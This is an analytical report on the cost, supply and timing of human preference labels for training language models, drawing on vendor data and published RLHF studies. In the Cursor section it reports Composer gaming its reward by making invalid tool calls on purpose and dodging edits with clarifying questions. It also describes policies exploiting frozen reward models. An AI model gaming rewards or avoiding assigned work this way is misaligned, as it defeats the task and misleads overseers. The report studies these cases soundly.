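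The buyer would pay more than the labor cost in every row. Under the assumptions from the chatbot example, breaks, quality checks and the vendor's margin multiply labor cost by about 2.4. The last row is also a low estimate, because the professionals in GDPval took more than an hour per comparison and three of them graded each answer. Three votes of one hour each would cost $333 in pay. Even with a single vote and no allowance for breaks or checks, a $500,000 contract would cover only about 2,900 such comparisons if the vendor kept 35% of the money.

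### When a specialist is worth the price

A specialist's label is worth more than a generalist's if it is right more often. The theory of learning from mislabeled examples, used in the previous section to compare extra votes with new pairs, also gives the number of generalist labels that one specialist label can replace:

$$\text{generalist labels replaced} = \left(\frac{2p_s - 1}{2p_g - 1}\right)^2$$

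Here $p_s$ is the probability that a specialist's label is right and $p_g$ is the same probability for a generalist.

If specialists earn 3.6 times as much as generalists and take the same time, each specialist label has to replace at least 3.6 generalist labels to be worth the extra pay. Specialists break even at 69% accuracy when generalists are right 60% of the time, and at 88% when generalists are right 70% of the time. Once generalists are right more than about 76% of the time, even a specialist who is always right is not worth the extra pay.

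Many everyday comparisons may not need a specialist. OpenAI's raters agreed about Reddit summaries as often as they would if each were right 83% of the time. Two studies of labeling tasks in ordinary language support the same conclusion. In *Crowdsourcing for Beyond Polarity Sentiment Analysis (2017)*, crowdworkers and two linguists with doctorates judged which emotions the same 1,000 groups of terms expressed. The two linguists cost as much as nineteen crowdworkers. Their judgments followed similar patterns to the crowd's, and the researchers concluded that the crowd could replace the experts. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 of their TikTok comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

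Neither study tested questions that require professional knowledge. The formula can mislead on such questions because it treats errors as random. Suppose a model gives two answers about the dose of a drug, and the wrong one sounds more confident. If 60% of generalists pick the wrong answer, collecting more of their labels teaches the reward model to prefer it more firmly. The buyer then needs someone who knows the right dose, or a reference the rater can check, whatever the price ratio.

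Generalists could judge every comparison first and pass only their disagreements to a specialist. For the 419-second comparison, two generalist votes cost $7.22. If the two generalists disagree 28% of the time, as OpenAI's raters did on summaries, sending those disagreements to the specialist adds an average of $3.62 per comparison. The total of $10.83 is only 16% below the $12.92 cost of sending every comparison to the specialist. With a lawyer at $400 an hour, the same arrangement would cost about $20 per comparison instead of $47. In both cases, the specialist never sees the pairs that the generalists agree on but get wrong.

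## How much rating labor the vendors can supply

A developer that can pay these prices still has to find enough raters. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a guide for recruiters, cites an estimate that outside providers do 69% of all data labeling. These vendors recruit people, test them, give them tasks, track their hours and check the results.

The vendors entered the business in different ways. Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of people to write and score answers for early chatbots. Mercor began in 2023 by matching foreign engineers with technology companies. It changed course after many AI developers asked it for professionals who could produce training data, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language investigation that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Its competitor micro1 also started in recruiting. Handshake, a job site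 for people early in their careers, and Turing, which built a pool of remote software developers, now offer their users AI training work. Snorkel AI sold software before it began selling finished datasets.

### From registered people to working raters

The biggest workforce numbers count people who have signed up. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), which announces Mercor's latest funding round, claims that the company's network has more than five million experts who are getting paid to train AI models. Most of them can't be, because Mercor's reported daily payouts of over $4 million would come to about 80 cents a day for each of five million people.

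Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2% of applicants, according to the Turkish news site bianet. If the five million are mostly applicants, it has accepted 50,000 to 100,000 people. This roughly fits the network of over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists that Foody described to Fast Company, according to Dagens PS. But only about 30,000 professionals work in a week, according to a Mercor figure reported by 凤凰网.

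For a developer, capacity means the number of usable comparisons that the right people can deliver:

$$\text{usable comparisons per week} = \frac{\text{qualified people} \times \text{hours each} \times \text{share accepted}}{\text{paid hours per comparison}}$$

Suppose a developer wants comparisons of long medical answers, and 1,500 of the 30,000 people working in a week are doctors who each work ten hours. A comparison that takes 419 seconds to judge uses about 11 minutes of paid time, including breaks and checks at the rate assumed earlier. If 80% of the labels pass, the doctors deliver about 65,000 usable comparisons a week. If the answers are about skin disease and only 30 of the doctors are dermatologists, the number falls to about 1,300. If the dermatologists must also read Swedish, there might be none available.

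Other vendors publish equally loose workforce figures, so revenue is a better guide to their relative size. Most of the revenue figures are annualized (recent sales scaled up to a full year) and gross (including what the vendor pays its workers). Foody put Mercor's revenue at $3 billion in a November post on X, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. The micro1 and Handshake figures are TechCrunch's, as reported by the business site Inc. Russia, and the Snorkel figures are from Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*.

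| Vendor | People | Gross revenue per year | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | over 5 million registered, about 30,000 working in a week | $3 billion | company claims, in Foody, 凤凰网 and NDTV |
| Surge AI | hundreds of thousands | over $1 billion | Fast Company, in Dagens PS |
| Handshake | not given | over $1 billion | TechCrunch, in Inc. Russia |
| micro1 | not given | $500 million | an unnamed source of TechCrunch's, in Inc. Russia |
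| Snorkel AI | tens of thousands | over $350 million | company claims, in Reuters |
| Scale AI | over 700,000 with degrees | not given | company claim, in 凤凰网 |
| Appen | over 1 million | not given | Lu |

Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents that Weinberg and Hornstein saw for *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About two-thirds of revenue goes to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story.

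By these numbers, the claim of $4 million a day is plausible for mid-2026 and may now be too low. Two-thirds of $614 million, spread over six months, is about $2.3 million a day. By June, when annualized revenue reached $2 billion, the same share would have been about $3.7 million a day. Foody's latest claim of $250 million in monthly sales implies over $5 million. Felicis' *the horizon of expertise*, a post by one of Mercor's investors, gave a much smaller average of $1.5 million a day around the time of the October 2025 funding round.

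### What developers spend

Lu, citing a 2025 Time investigation, reports that each major AI developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on human-made training data. The figure is second-hand and more than a year old, but vendor revenue suggests it is about right. The five revenue figures in the table add up to about $5.9 billion. If six large developers paid all of that, each would spend just under $1 billion. However, smaller customers pay some of it, and the total leaves out Scale, Turing and Appen.

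Comparing data costs with the cost of training compute, the computing power developers use to train their models, is harder because developers don't publish the two side by side. Inc. Russia reports that some researchers think spending on data could one day match spending on computing, which implies that data costs less today but not how much less. Mercor claims that human expertise, not compute, is now the bottleneck in automating work, but the company sells human expertise, so its word alone is weak evidence.

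For comparisons that need specialists, however, the supply of people seems to be a tighter limit than money. At the prices worked out earlier, $1 billion would buy about 32 million specialist comparisons of long answers. Producing them in a year would take more than 11,000 specialists working ten hours every week. That is over a third of the number of people who work through Mercor in a week, across all fields.

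### An upper bound

Mercor's payouts give a rough upper limit on the labor one vendor could supply. At the average pay of $111 an hour used earlier, $4 million a day pays for about 36,000 hours. At the $90 average Mercor now reports, it would pay for about 44,000. These totals work out to eight to ten hours a week for each of the 30,000 people.

| If every hour went to comparing | Comparisons per day at $111 an hour | Comparisons per day at $90 an hour |
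|---|---|---|
| Two chatbot replies (57 seconds) | 2.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Two long answers about a document (419 seconds) | 310,000 | 382,000 |
| Professional work products (1 hour) | 36,000 | 44,000 |

By a similar calculation, the five vendors with known revenue could together supply about a million comparisons of long answers a day if each paid two-thirds of its revenue to raters at $90 an hour. Vendors that rely on cheaper generalists would get more hours for the same money. Snorkel would get fewer because it sells finished data and spends part of its revenue on software that checks the data.

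Developers actually receive far fewer comparisons. Breaks, training and quality checks alone would cut Mercor's 310,000 a day to about 200,000. If a tenth of the paid hours went to comparisons, that would leave 20,000. Mercor has more than 100 customers, and if the largest took a fifth of these comparisons, it would get 4,000 a day, or 28,000 a week. Both shares are guesses, since Mercor doesn't publish how its hours divide among kinds of work or customers.

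### Where the hours go

Worker accounts suggest that comparing answers is a small part of the work. According to 凤凰网, Katya, a former journalist, joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people made up questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a rubric, a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. Each task took several hours. Other workers graded the rubrics, or wrote out every step of the reasoning behind an ideal answer so that a model could learn to imitate it.

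Some projects ask for "stumpers", requests that the current model gets wrong. One retail specialist spent hours on each, trying to find an inventory dashboard that a model could not build. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, which would still have been enough for about 30 comparisons of long answers.

The most elaborate work is what Mercor calls world-building. A team of lawyers, consultants or bankers acts out a business project, such as deciding whether a fictional mining company should move into data centers, and produces a hundred or more emails, forecasts and presentations. Another team uses these files to write tasks that a model fails when working inside the simulated company, then writes rubrics for them. One worker recalled spending 16-hour days making the files.

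El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes the same division of labor. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, is on a team of 40 that writes tasks based on invented cases, and a separate team reviews the model's answers. One task is to write the social history of a pupil who needs special support, using interview notes, school records and a medical report. In Mercor's job listing *Finance Expert*, bankers build a financial model and then write the rubric that a grader will use to mark an AI model's attempt.

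Developers buy rubrics and simulated companies partly because earlier training on people's ratings produced chatbots that sounded intelligent but were still unreliable. Programming was different because a computer can test whether code runs. Rubrics and simulated companies are attempts to create similar tests for work that has no automatic check. They also last longer than a comparison, which covers only one pair of answers. A rubric can grade any number of later answers.

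Some people still do rating work. In her second project, Katya assessed real conversations between users and a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Mint describes a former automotive journalist who spends 20 to 30 hours a week criticizing a model's attempts at news articles. A developer that wanted more comparisons could also move people from other work fairly easily, because a lawyer who can write a rubric for a contract can usually choose the better of two contracts. The low number of comparisons therefore reflects what developers choose to buy as well as what vendors can supply.

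### Is labor really scarce?

Foody says developers want three to four times as much work as Mercor can deliver, according to Dagens PS. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because at June's annualized revenue of $2 billion it would mean orders worth $6 billion to $8 billion a year, more than the combined revenue of the five vendors in the table. Developers may ask several vendors for the same experts, in which case each vendor would count the whole request as its own unmet demand. A company raising money also has reason to describe its market as short of supply.

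Many workers describe a shortage of tasks. On Katya's second project, managers would announce that new tasks were coming in half an hour, and everyone in the chat channel would drop what they were doing to grab some before they ran out. bianet reports that Victoria, a communications specialist, was billing 20 hours a week before her project tripled its workforce. In her last two weeks she billed three hours and spent much of the rest of her time refreshing the page, unpaid.

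Both accounts can be right if vendors have plenty of educated people but too few with a particular skill available when needed. Advertised pay of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys fits this explanation. The requirements can be very narrow. One advertisement sought an expert in the humor of North American teenagers who could explain its slang in clear, logical language.

Rare specialists often already have demanding jobs, and higher pay can't free much of their time. Kozak works about 20 hours a week for Mercor, many of them in the evening after her full-time job. Melania Poonacha, a doctor in San Francisco who works 50 to 60 hours a week on hospital night shifts, adds about ten hours on her days off.

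As models improve, fewer people can also find their mistakes. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge, told Fast Company that he writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, then enters them into the latest ChatGPT and gets an answer in half an hour. Judging which of two answers is better may be easier than inventing a problem the model can't solve, but it too becomes harder when both answers are good.

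Vendors will also have to share their specialists among more customers. Makers of large AI models supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, but the company expects their share to fall below a third by 2030 as it sells more to other businesses. Foody writes that both groups draw on the same network of experts. If revenue shifts as expected, much of Mercor's future growth will not add to the labor available for training the most advanced models.

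### Screening and raters who use AI

Vendors screen applicants mainly through video interviews with an AI model. This lets them process large numbers of people, but the interviews may not pick the right ones. bianet found online discussions in which people with doctorates and experience in AI training said they could not get a contract and saw no pattern in who did. Accepted workers then need time to learn each project's instructions.

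Once raters start work, the main threat to quality is that they let a chatbot do it. The developer then pays human rates, such as $90 an hour, for an AI model's judgments. The major vendors forbid this, and Mercor requires workers to install software that tracks their time and activity. Mint reports that Mercor acknowledged to the Wall Street Journal that it had caught some people using AI to critique AI.

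Time pressure makes cheating more tempting. When the retail specialist's limit fell to three and a half hours, she switched off the tracking software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to change her request so that they would fail. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded machine-written and, if it did, rewrite it. A reviewer can examine a long text like hers, but someone who just clicks on whichever of two answers a chatbot picks leaves no text, so vendors have to rely on the tracking software or compare the person's choices with other people's.

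Tight time limits also distort the vendors' records. Chris, a television writer, read instructions with the timer off to look faster, and when a task ran over its limit he finished it unpaid. If many workers do this, comparisons take longer than the vendors record, and a developer that plans its labeling from those records will overestimate how many comparisons workers can complete in a given time.

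### Losing a vendor or a project

A developer can suddenly lose a vendor's capacity. In March 2026, attackers got into Mercor's systems through another company's software, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor. The work had not resumed by late July, according to 茄子. The breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers, and led to several class-action lawsuits. The screenshots are a risk to developers as well as workers, because they may show prompts and answers from unreleased models.

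Developers can reduce this risk by using several vendors, but then they have to train raters and check quality at each one. A vendor's ownership can also complicate the choice. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which had long supplied OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

Customers are the ones who cancel projects. Katya's first project paused two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Deniz lost his place at the Russian company Yandex when his team of 30 learned by email that their two-year project had ended. Mimi, a screenwriter, heard for five weeks that a Mercor project was about to restart. When it did, it had more requirements and shorter time limits.

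For relabeling, these interruptions matter more than the number of raters a vendor has signed up. A developer that labels in rounds needs raters who remember the instructions from the last round, but people who need a steady income will look for other work in between. To deal with this, Mercor keeps one job listing open for each field, even when it has no project running, and recruits from the applicants when a project starts, though they may no longer be available by then.

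## How long a label takes to arrive and take effect

Suppose a developer can get either a million comparisons in six weeks or ten thousand tomorrow. The first option has higher throughput, at almost 24,000 comparisons a day, but the second has a shorter turnaround.

The better choice depends on what the developer needs to learn. If the policy started writing 400-word answers this week, 10,000 comparisons delivered tomorrow are probably enough to show whether people like them, and the policy will still be writing that way when the labels arrive. By the time a million comparisons arrive in six weeks, further training may have changed the answers again, and the labels would be out of date. Volume matters more for a rare fault, because a problem that appears in one pair out of 10,000 would turn up about once in the smaller batch and about a hundred times in the larger one.

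### From sampled answer to changed policy

A label passes through several stages before it changes the policy, and people do the work in the middle ones.

| Stage | What happens | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The policy writes two or more answers to each prompt | computers |
| Instructions | The developer and vendor agree on what raters should look for, and raters learn it | people |
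| Rating | Raters read the answers and choose | people |
| Checks | The vendor and developer look for poor labels and remove them | people, with software |
| Reward-model update | The reward model trains on the new labels | computers |
| Policy update | The policy trains against the new scores | computers |
| Evaluation | The developer tests the new policy | computers and people |

A label takes effect before the new policy is evaluated, but a developer who wants to test the policy before sampling from it again can't start the next round until the tests finish.

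Instructions take longest in the first round. Lambert describes them as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Ziegler and colleagues also gave their vendor, Scale AI, about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves, as examples for raters to learn from. Raters who stay for later rounds already know most of this.

Checking raters is slow because it takes many labels to tell a poor rater from an unlucky one. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, 5% of the requests went to five raters each, so about a fifth of all judgments were on shared requests. If a good rater agrees with others 72% of the time and a careless one 60%, it takes about 60 shared comparisons to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. By then the careless rater will have judged about 280 comparisons, more than four hours of work at 57 seconds each, and a system that trains on labels as they arrive will already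 have used them.

### How many comparisons are in progress

Little's law, a standard result about queues, connects throughput and turnaround. When work flows steadily,

$$\text{comparisons in progress} = \text{throughput} \times \text{turnaround}$$

If raters deliver 100,000 comparisons a week and each takes two weeks from sampling to training, 200,000 comparisons are in progress at any time. They compare answers from a policy up to two weeks old. If the developer finds a mistake in the instructions, it may have to throw away much of this work. At the $1.18 calculated earlier for a short chatbot comparison, the full 200,000 would cost $236,000, although the developer could cancel those that nobody had judged yet.

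Nearly all of the 200,000 comparisons are waiting. Judging 100,000 chatbot comparisons a week, at 89 seconds each, takes about 2,500 paid hours. If each rater works ten hours a week, that is about 250 people, so raters are looking at no more than 250 comparisons at once. The others are in a queue, in a finished batch the vendor has not delivered, or in a file the developer has not used yet.

Smaller batches therefore shorten turnaround much more than faster judging, which has little effect. When a vendor delivers once a week, a finished comparison waits an average of three and a half days to be delivered, compared with half a day when the vendor delivers daily.

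Hiring more raters shortens turnaround unless the developer sends them proportionally more work. If throughput doubles from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons a week while 200,000 remain in progress, turnaround falls from two weeks to one. If the developer also doubles the number in progress, turnaround stays at two weeks.

### Two early designs

Ziegler and colleagues designed their system to keep the labels as fresh as possible. Their program collected some labels before training and the rest on a schedule while the policy trained. By the time the policy had completed a fraction $x$ of its training, raters had to have delivered this share of the remaining labels:

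$$1 - (1 - x)^2$$

The formula requires 75% of the labels by the halfway point. The reward model was trained once before the policy started training and 19 more times during the run, with the same number of new labels between retrainings. This implies that the first retraining came after about 2.5% of the policy's training and that the last reward model was used for the final 22%. This schedule makes sense if the policy's answers change fastest at the start.

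The program's queue of at least 1,000 requests kept the raters busy, but it also meant they judged older answers. If they returned 500 judgments an hour, each request would wait about two hours.

The program also collected a steady stream of mixed comparisons, each with two answers from the original policy and two from the current one. The researchers used them mainly to measure progress, but could also add them to the reward model's training data. Mixed comparisons show raters more variety than the current policy produces alone, which could help when all its answers have the same fault.

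Scale had to do significant work to make its quality checks function at this speed, and even then the researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished. They partly blame this for their failure to notice that raters were rewarding copied sentences. Software bugs were also hard to find while labeling and training ran together, so the researchers often switched to one-off labeling to look for a bug and then switched back.

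In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) kept training their policy while they waited for labels. The policy played video games, and a rater chose between two 1.7-second clips at a time. In the runs with human raters, someone labeled new clips about every six hours. In that time, training went through about 12 iterations of 100,000 steps each, or 1.2 million steps (a step is one action in the game). The oldest clips in each batch therefore showed the policy as it had been more than a million steps earlier.

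A full run of 500 iterations takes about ten days at this pace, but the raters worked for only about nine hours of it. The run used 6,800 labels, and the researchers estimated that raters could label 750 pairs an hour. The researchers asked for fewer labels as training went on. By their formula, a rater would judge about 560 pairs on the first six-hourly visit, which takes 45 minutes, and about 60 on the last, which takes five.

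Runs like this depend on raters keeping to a schedule. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which one rater departed from the usual schedule and disrupted training. They point out that much research avoids this problem by using simulated raters, which always answer immediately.

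### A vendor's timetable

Buying labels from a vendor is much slower than either design. Lambert describes a typical contract as running for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The developer discards much of the early batches and aims for the labels to visibly improve the model by week four or five.

Lambert writes that developers must book raters weeks in advance for high-demand subjects such as mathematics and coding. If the booking takes three weeks and the improvement appears in week four or five of deliveries, the developer sees a better model seven or eight weeks after deciding to buy labels. Some vendors have also missed deadlines and delivered only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

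Postponing is difficult once the raters are booked, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead. Lambert gives the example of a team buying human preferences for the first time. The labels arrive on schedule but take effect late or not at all. The training software isn't ready to use the early batches, so the team can't tell the vendor what to change. By the final weeks, the team is still paying for comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust.

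The delay is shorter in later rounds because the instructions are already written and the raters know them. It then depends mainly on the weekly delivery schedule. A comparison judged on the first day of the week isn't delivered until the end of the week, and the developer still has to check the batch, update the reward model and train the policy.

### Faster crowds

Some companies sell faster labeling. VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days* describes a startup that offers users of apps such as Duolingo and Candy Crush a short rating task in place of an ad. Rapidata claims to reach 15 to 20 million people, collect up to 1.5 million judgments an hour, and return results in hours or minutes instead of weeks.

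Rapidata's product page *Replace the reward model with real humans* gives a lower rate for live use during training, a little over 6,000 judgments a minute, or about 360,000 an hour. In the live method described in Rapidata's *Online RLHF*, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt and people compare them, which yields a winner and seven preference pairs. If each pair needs five votes, 6,000 judgments would cover about 170 prompts, and people could judge two million answers in about a day. The reward model scored that many in each of Ziegler and colleagues' runs. For material that people can judge this quickly, a developer might not need a reward model.

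But the material has to be very short. A person who spends ten seconds on a task can read about 40 words at normal speed. That is enough time to choose between two images, two voice clips or two one-line replies, but not between two 500-word stories. Few people playing a phone game will be qualified to compare legal documents. All of these figures are the company's own claims.

### Learning from users' reactions

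The fastest human signal comes from people already using the model. When users accept a suggestion, undo a change or complain, the developer gets a judgment without sending anything to a vendor. These reactions are usually not comparisons, because the user sees only one answer. Some products ask users to choose between two answers. Lambert shows a ChatGPT example where the two were so similar that the choice would have meant little.

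Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has described two systems that train on users' reactions. One is its Tab model, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Releasing a new version of the model and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so about 25 to 33 million arrive in that time.

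Cursor trains Tab directly on the reactions, without a reward model. In a simplified version of its scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Training therefore favors making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and their acceptance rate was 28% higher. For the same number of requests, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total. Nearly all of the gain came from leaving out suggestions users would have rejected.

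The other system trains Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Cursor described the system in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs automatic tests to catch serious declines and releases the new version if the results are good. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the whole cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day.

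This speed keeps the training data close to the current model's behavior. Cursor still needs large batches, because individual reactions are noisy. In tests on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, and Cursor doesn't say how many cycles they took.

Fast feedback did not prevent Cursor's Composer model from gaming its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

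In another case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Both problems arise because, as with Tab's rewards, doing nothing earns zero and an attempt that is likely to fail earns less on average. Cursor wanted Tab to stay silent in such cases, but Composer was avoiding the work it was supposed to do.

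Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of gaming more likely but also easier to notice, because users trying to get something done will complain. This holds only for problems that affect the reward. Cursor noticed the fall in editing by monitoring how often the model edited, and then had to change the reward, which had never penalized the model for code it didn't write.

User reactions also leave a lot out:

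- They cover only what users notice. A programmer may accept code with a security flaw, and someone asking about a drug may thank the model for a wrong dose.
- They can reward flattery, since people tend to like answers that agree with them.
- They come only after release. A developer can't use them to find out whether a new model is safe enough to release in the first place.
- They require many users. A specialist product with a few hundred customers would take far longer to collect enough reactions.

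The delay will also grow as models take on longer tasks. Cursor gets most reactions within an hour of an edit, but it expects future models to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Each reaction would be more informative, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work.

### Waiting or continuing

While waiting for labels, the developer can pause the policy's training or let it continue. If training pauses, the labels will still apply however long they take, because the policy keeps writing the same kind of answers.

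Stopping a training run to wait for labels leaves computers idle and loses time. If the run uses 1,000 processors that rent for $2 an hour each, a six-hour wait costs $12,000, a day costs $48,000, and two weeks cost $672,000, which is more than the typical labeling contract. For a small experiment on eight processors, two weeks of waiting costs only about $5,400, which researchers might reasonably accept.

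A developer can avoid most of the idle time by giving the computers other work. Labeling in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues recommended, allows this. The developer doesn't update the policy while people label a batch of its answers, so the vendor has time to finish its checks before any label reaches the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues also cite a 2016 study of a dialogue system, which found in simulation that batches worked about as well as continuous labeling.

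If labeling a batch takes two weeks and the other stages together take one week, a developer can complete eight rounds in six months. If labeling takes two days, the developer can complete 20.

If training continues while labels are being collected, the computers stay busy, but the labels apply to an older policy's behavior. Ibarz and colleagues tested the extreme case by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new policies against them with no further labels. In three of the nine games, the results were much worse than when labeling continued. The policies found ways to raise the predicted reward while their real scores fell. With continued labeling, new labels could be used to lower the predicted reward for such tricks as soon as they became common, and any drops in score were temporary.

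The experiment shows the harm of having no new labels but doesn't measure the harm of having late ones. It used simulated labels, which arrived at the end of each iteration instead of every six hours. Runs with human raters did worse than runs with simulated labels in three games. The paper attributes this to labeling mistakes and to raters who rewarded something other than points, but the human labels also arrived later, so the delay could explain some of the difference.

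Late labels are still useful. If raters label 400-word answers as too long, and the policy is writing 600 words by the time the labels arrive, the labels still push the score in the right direction, but they don't measure how much worse 600 words is than 400. Lambert notes that developers loosely call preference data "on-policy" when the labeled answers come from the current family of models, not only the latest version. Ackermann and colleagues' reweighting method could also make better use of slightly old labels.

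Many systems combine the two approaches. Ziegler and colleagues' program, for example, paused only when labels fell behind schedule. Rapidata sets a time limit on each request, after which training continues with the votes that have arrived. However, difficult pairs take longest to judge, so they are the most likely to be short of votes. Cursor effectively waits for its users in each cycle, but the wait is only a few hours and the users are working anyway.

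The length of the training run limits these choices. A run like the ones Ibarz and colleagues describe takes about ten days and receives new human labels about 40 times. With weekly deliveries from a vendor, it would receive them once.

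## How many comparisons production training has collected each week

Outsiders know little about how many human comparisons the large developers collect. Lambert describes cutting-edge research in this field as often hidden inside large technology companies. Even for Claude and Llama 2, two well-known cases of repeated relabeling, *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that outside researchers lack full access to the data and training details. Developers did publish enough about four training programs from 2022 to 2024 to give some idea of the rating work involved. They have long since replaced those models, so the numbers don't show how many comparisons the same companies collect now.

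The total number of comparisons can mislead because it includes answers from models the developer no longer uses. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, for example, raters compared summaries from the current policy, the starting policy, other models and the people who wrote the original Reddit posts. Only some of the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released include the newest policy.

Assuming each comparison takes two minutes of paid time, a rater completes 30 an hour, which gives a rough estimate of each program's labeling hours. Two minutes is somewhat longer than the 89 seconds estimated earlier for a pair of short chatbot replies.

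### OpenAI's rankings

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors labeled data for it. To save time, they ranked four to nine answers to each prompt instead of comparing two. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model's training set of 33,207 prompts held between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

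The number of pairs overstates how much the raters contributed, because the pairs within a ranking depend on each other. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, the choice of A over C follows. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfit after a single pass, learning the particular examples instead of a general rule.

The number of answers is a better measure of the work. The raters ranked between 133,000 and 299,000 answers, as many as 66,000 to 149,000 pairwise comparisons would contain. At two minutes per comparison, that would take 2,200 to 5,000 hours, or 55 to 125 hours for each of 40 contractors. The real figure was probably higher, because raters also had to score each answer from 1 to 7 and make several yes-or-no judgments about it.

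OpenAI did little relabeling for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons covered answers from models trained only to imitate human-written examples, and some covered answers from models also trained with reinforcement learning. The published dataset tables give the number of prompts but not how long the labeling took, so they don't show how many comparisons were collected each week.

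### Anthropic's weekly updates

Anthropic came closer to steady relabeling, updating its reward model and policy roughly once a week for about five weeks (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Crowdworkers talked to a model through a chat window. They wrote a message, saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The data came from three kinds of model:

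- 86,000 comparisons covered replies from a language model that had not yet learned from human preferences.
- 54,000 covered replies from a similar model after a reward model had picked the best of several attempts, usually 16.
- 22,000 covered replies from policies that had trained against a reward model. These came from the weekly stage.

Only 14% of the 162,000 comparisons came from the weekly stage. It averaged 4,400 comparisons a week, or about 147 rater-hours, which fifteen people working ten hours each could supply. Anthropic's actual workforce was similarly small, with about 20 crowdworkers producing roughly 80% of the data.

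Each week, the researchers added the new comparisons to all the earlier ones and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so they deployed several versions to crowdworkers at once to keep some variety and to see which version people preferred. Because the labels were split among these versions, the newest policy probably got fewer than 4,400 labels a week.

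Even so, the newer labels seem to have been more useful than the older ones. The researchers trained one policy with 44,000 comparisons from the first group and another with the same number split evenly among the three groups. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The mixed data also included replies that a reward model had selected, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates.

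The newer comparisons were also harder to predict. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on test comparisons from the first group, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. The researchers took this as a sign that answers get harder to tell apart as they improve.

Anthropic's totals undercount the pairs that crowdworkers judged, because Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference. Raters in He and colleagues' study chose "neutral" for helpfulness 31% of the time. If Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the weakest option equally often, they judged about 32,000 pairs to produce the 22,000 comparisons that were kept.

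The weekly labels also covered only helpfulness. Earlier, crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse of each pair. Those labels taught the reward model what to avoid, but little about how to respond well to a harmful request. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers pick the better reply rather than the worse one.

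### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Meta published a much more detailed weekly record for Llama 2, a language model it released openly in 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 weekly batches totaling 1,418,091 comparisons, an average of about 101,000 a week. The table shows six of the batches.

| Weekly batch | Comparisons | Average answer length (tokens) | Rater-hours at two minutes each |
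|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 159 | 185 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 183 | 1,210 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 210 | 2,810 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 230 | 4,560 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 251 | 6,040 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 259 | 8,310 |

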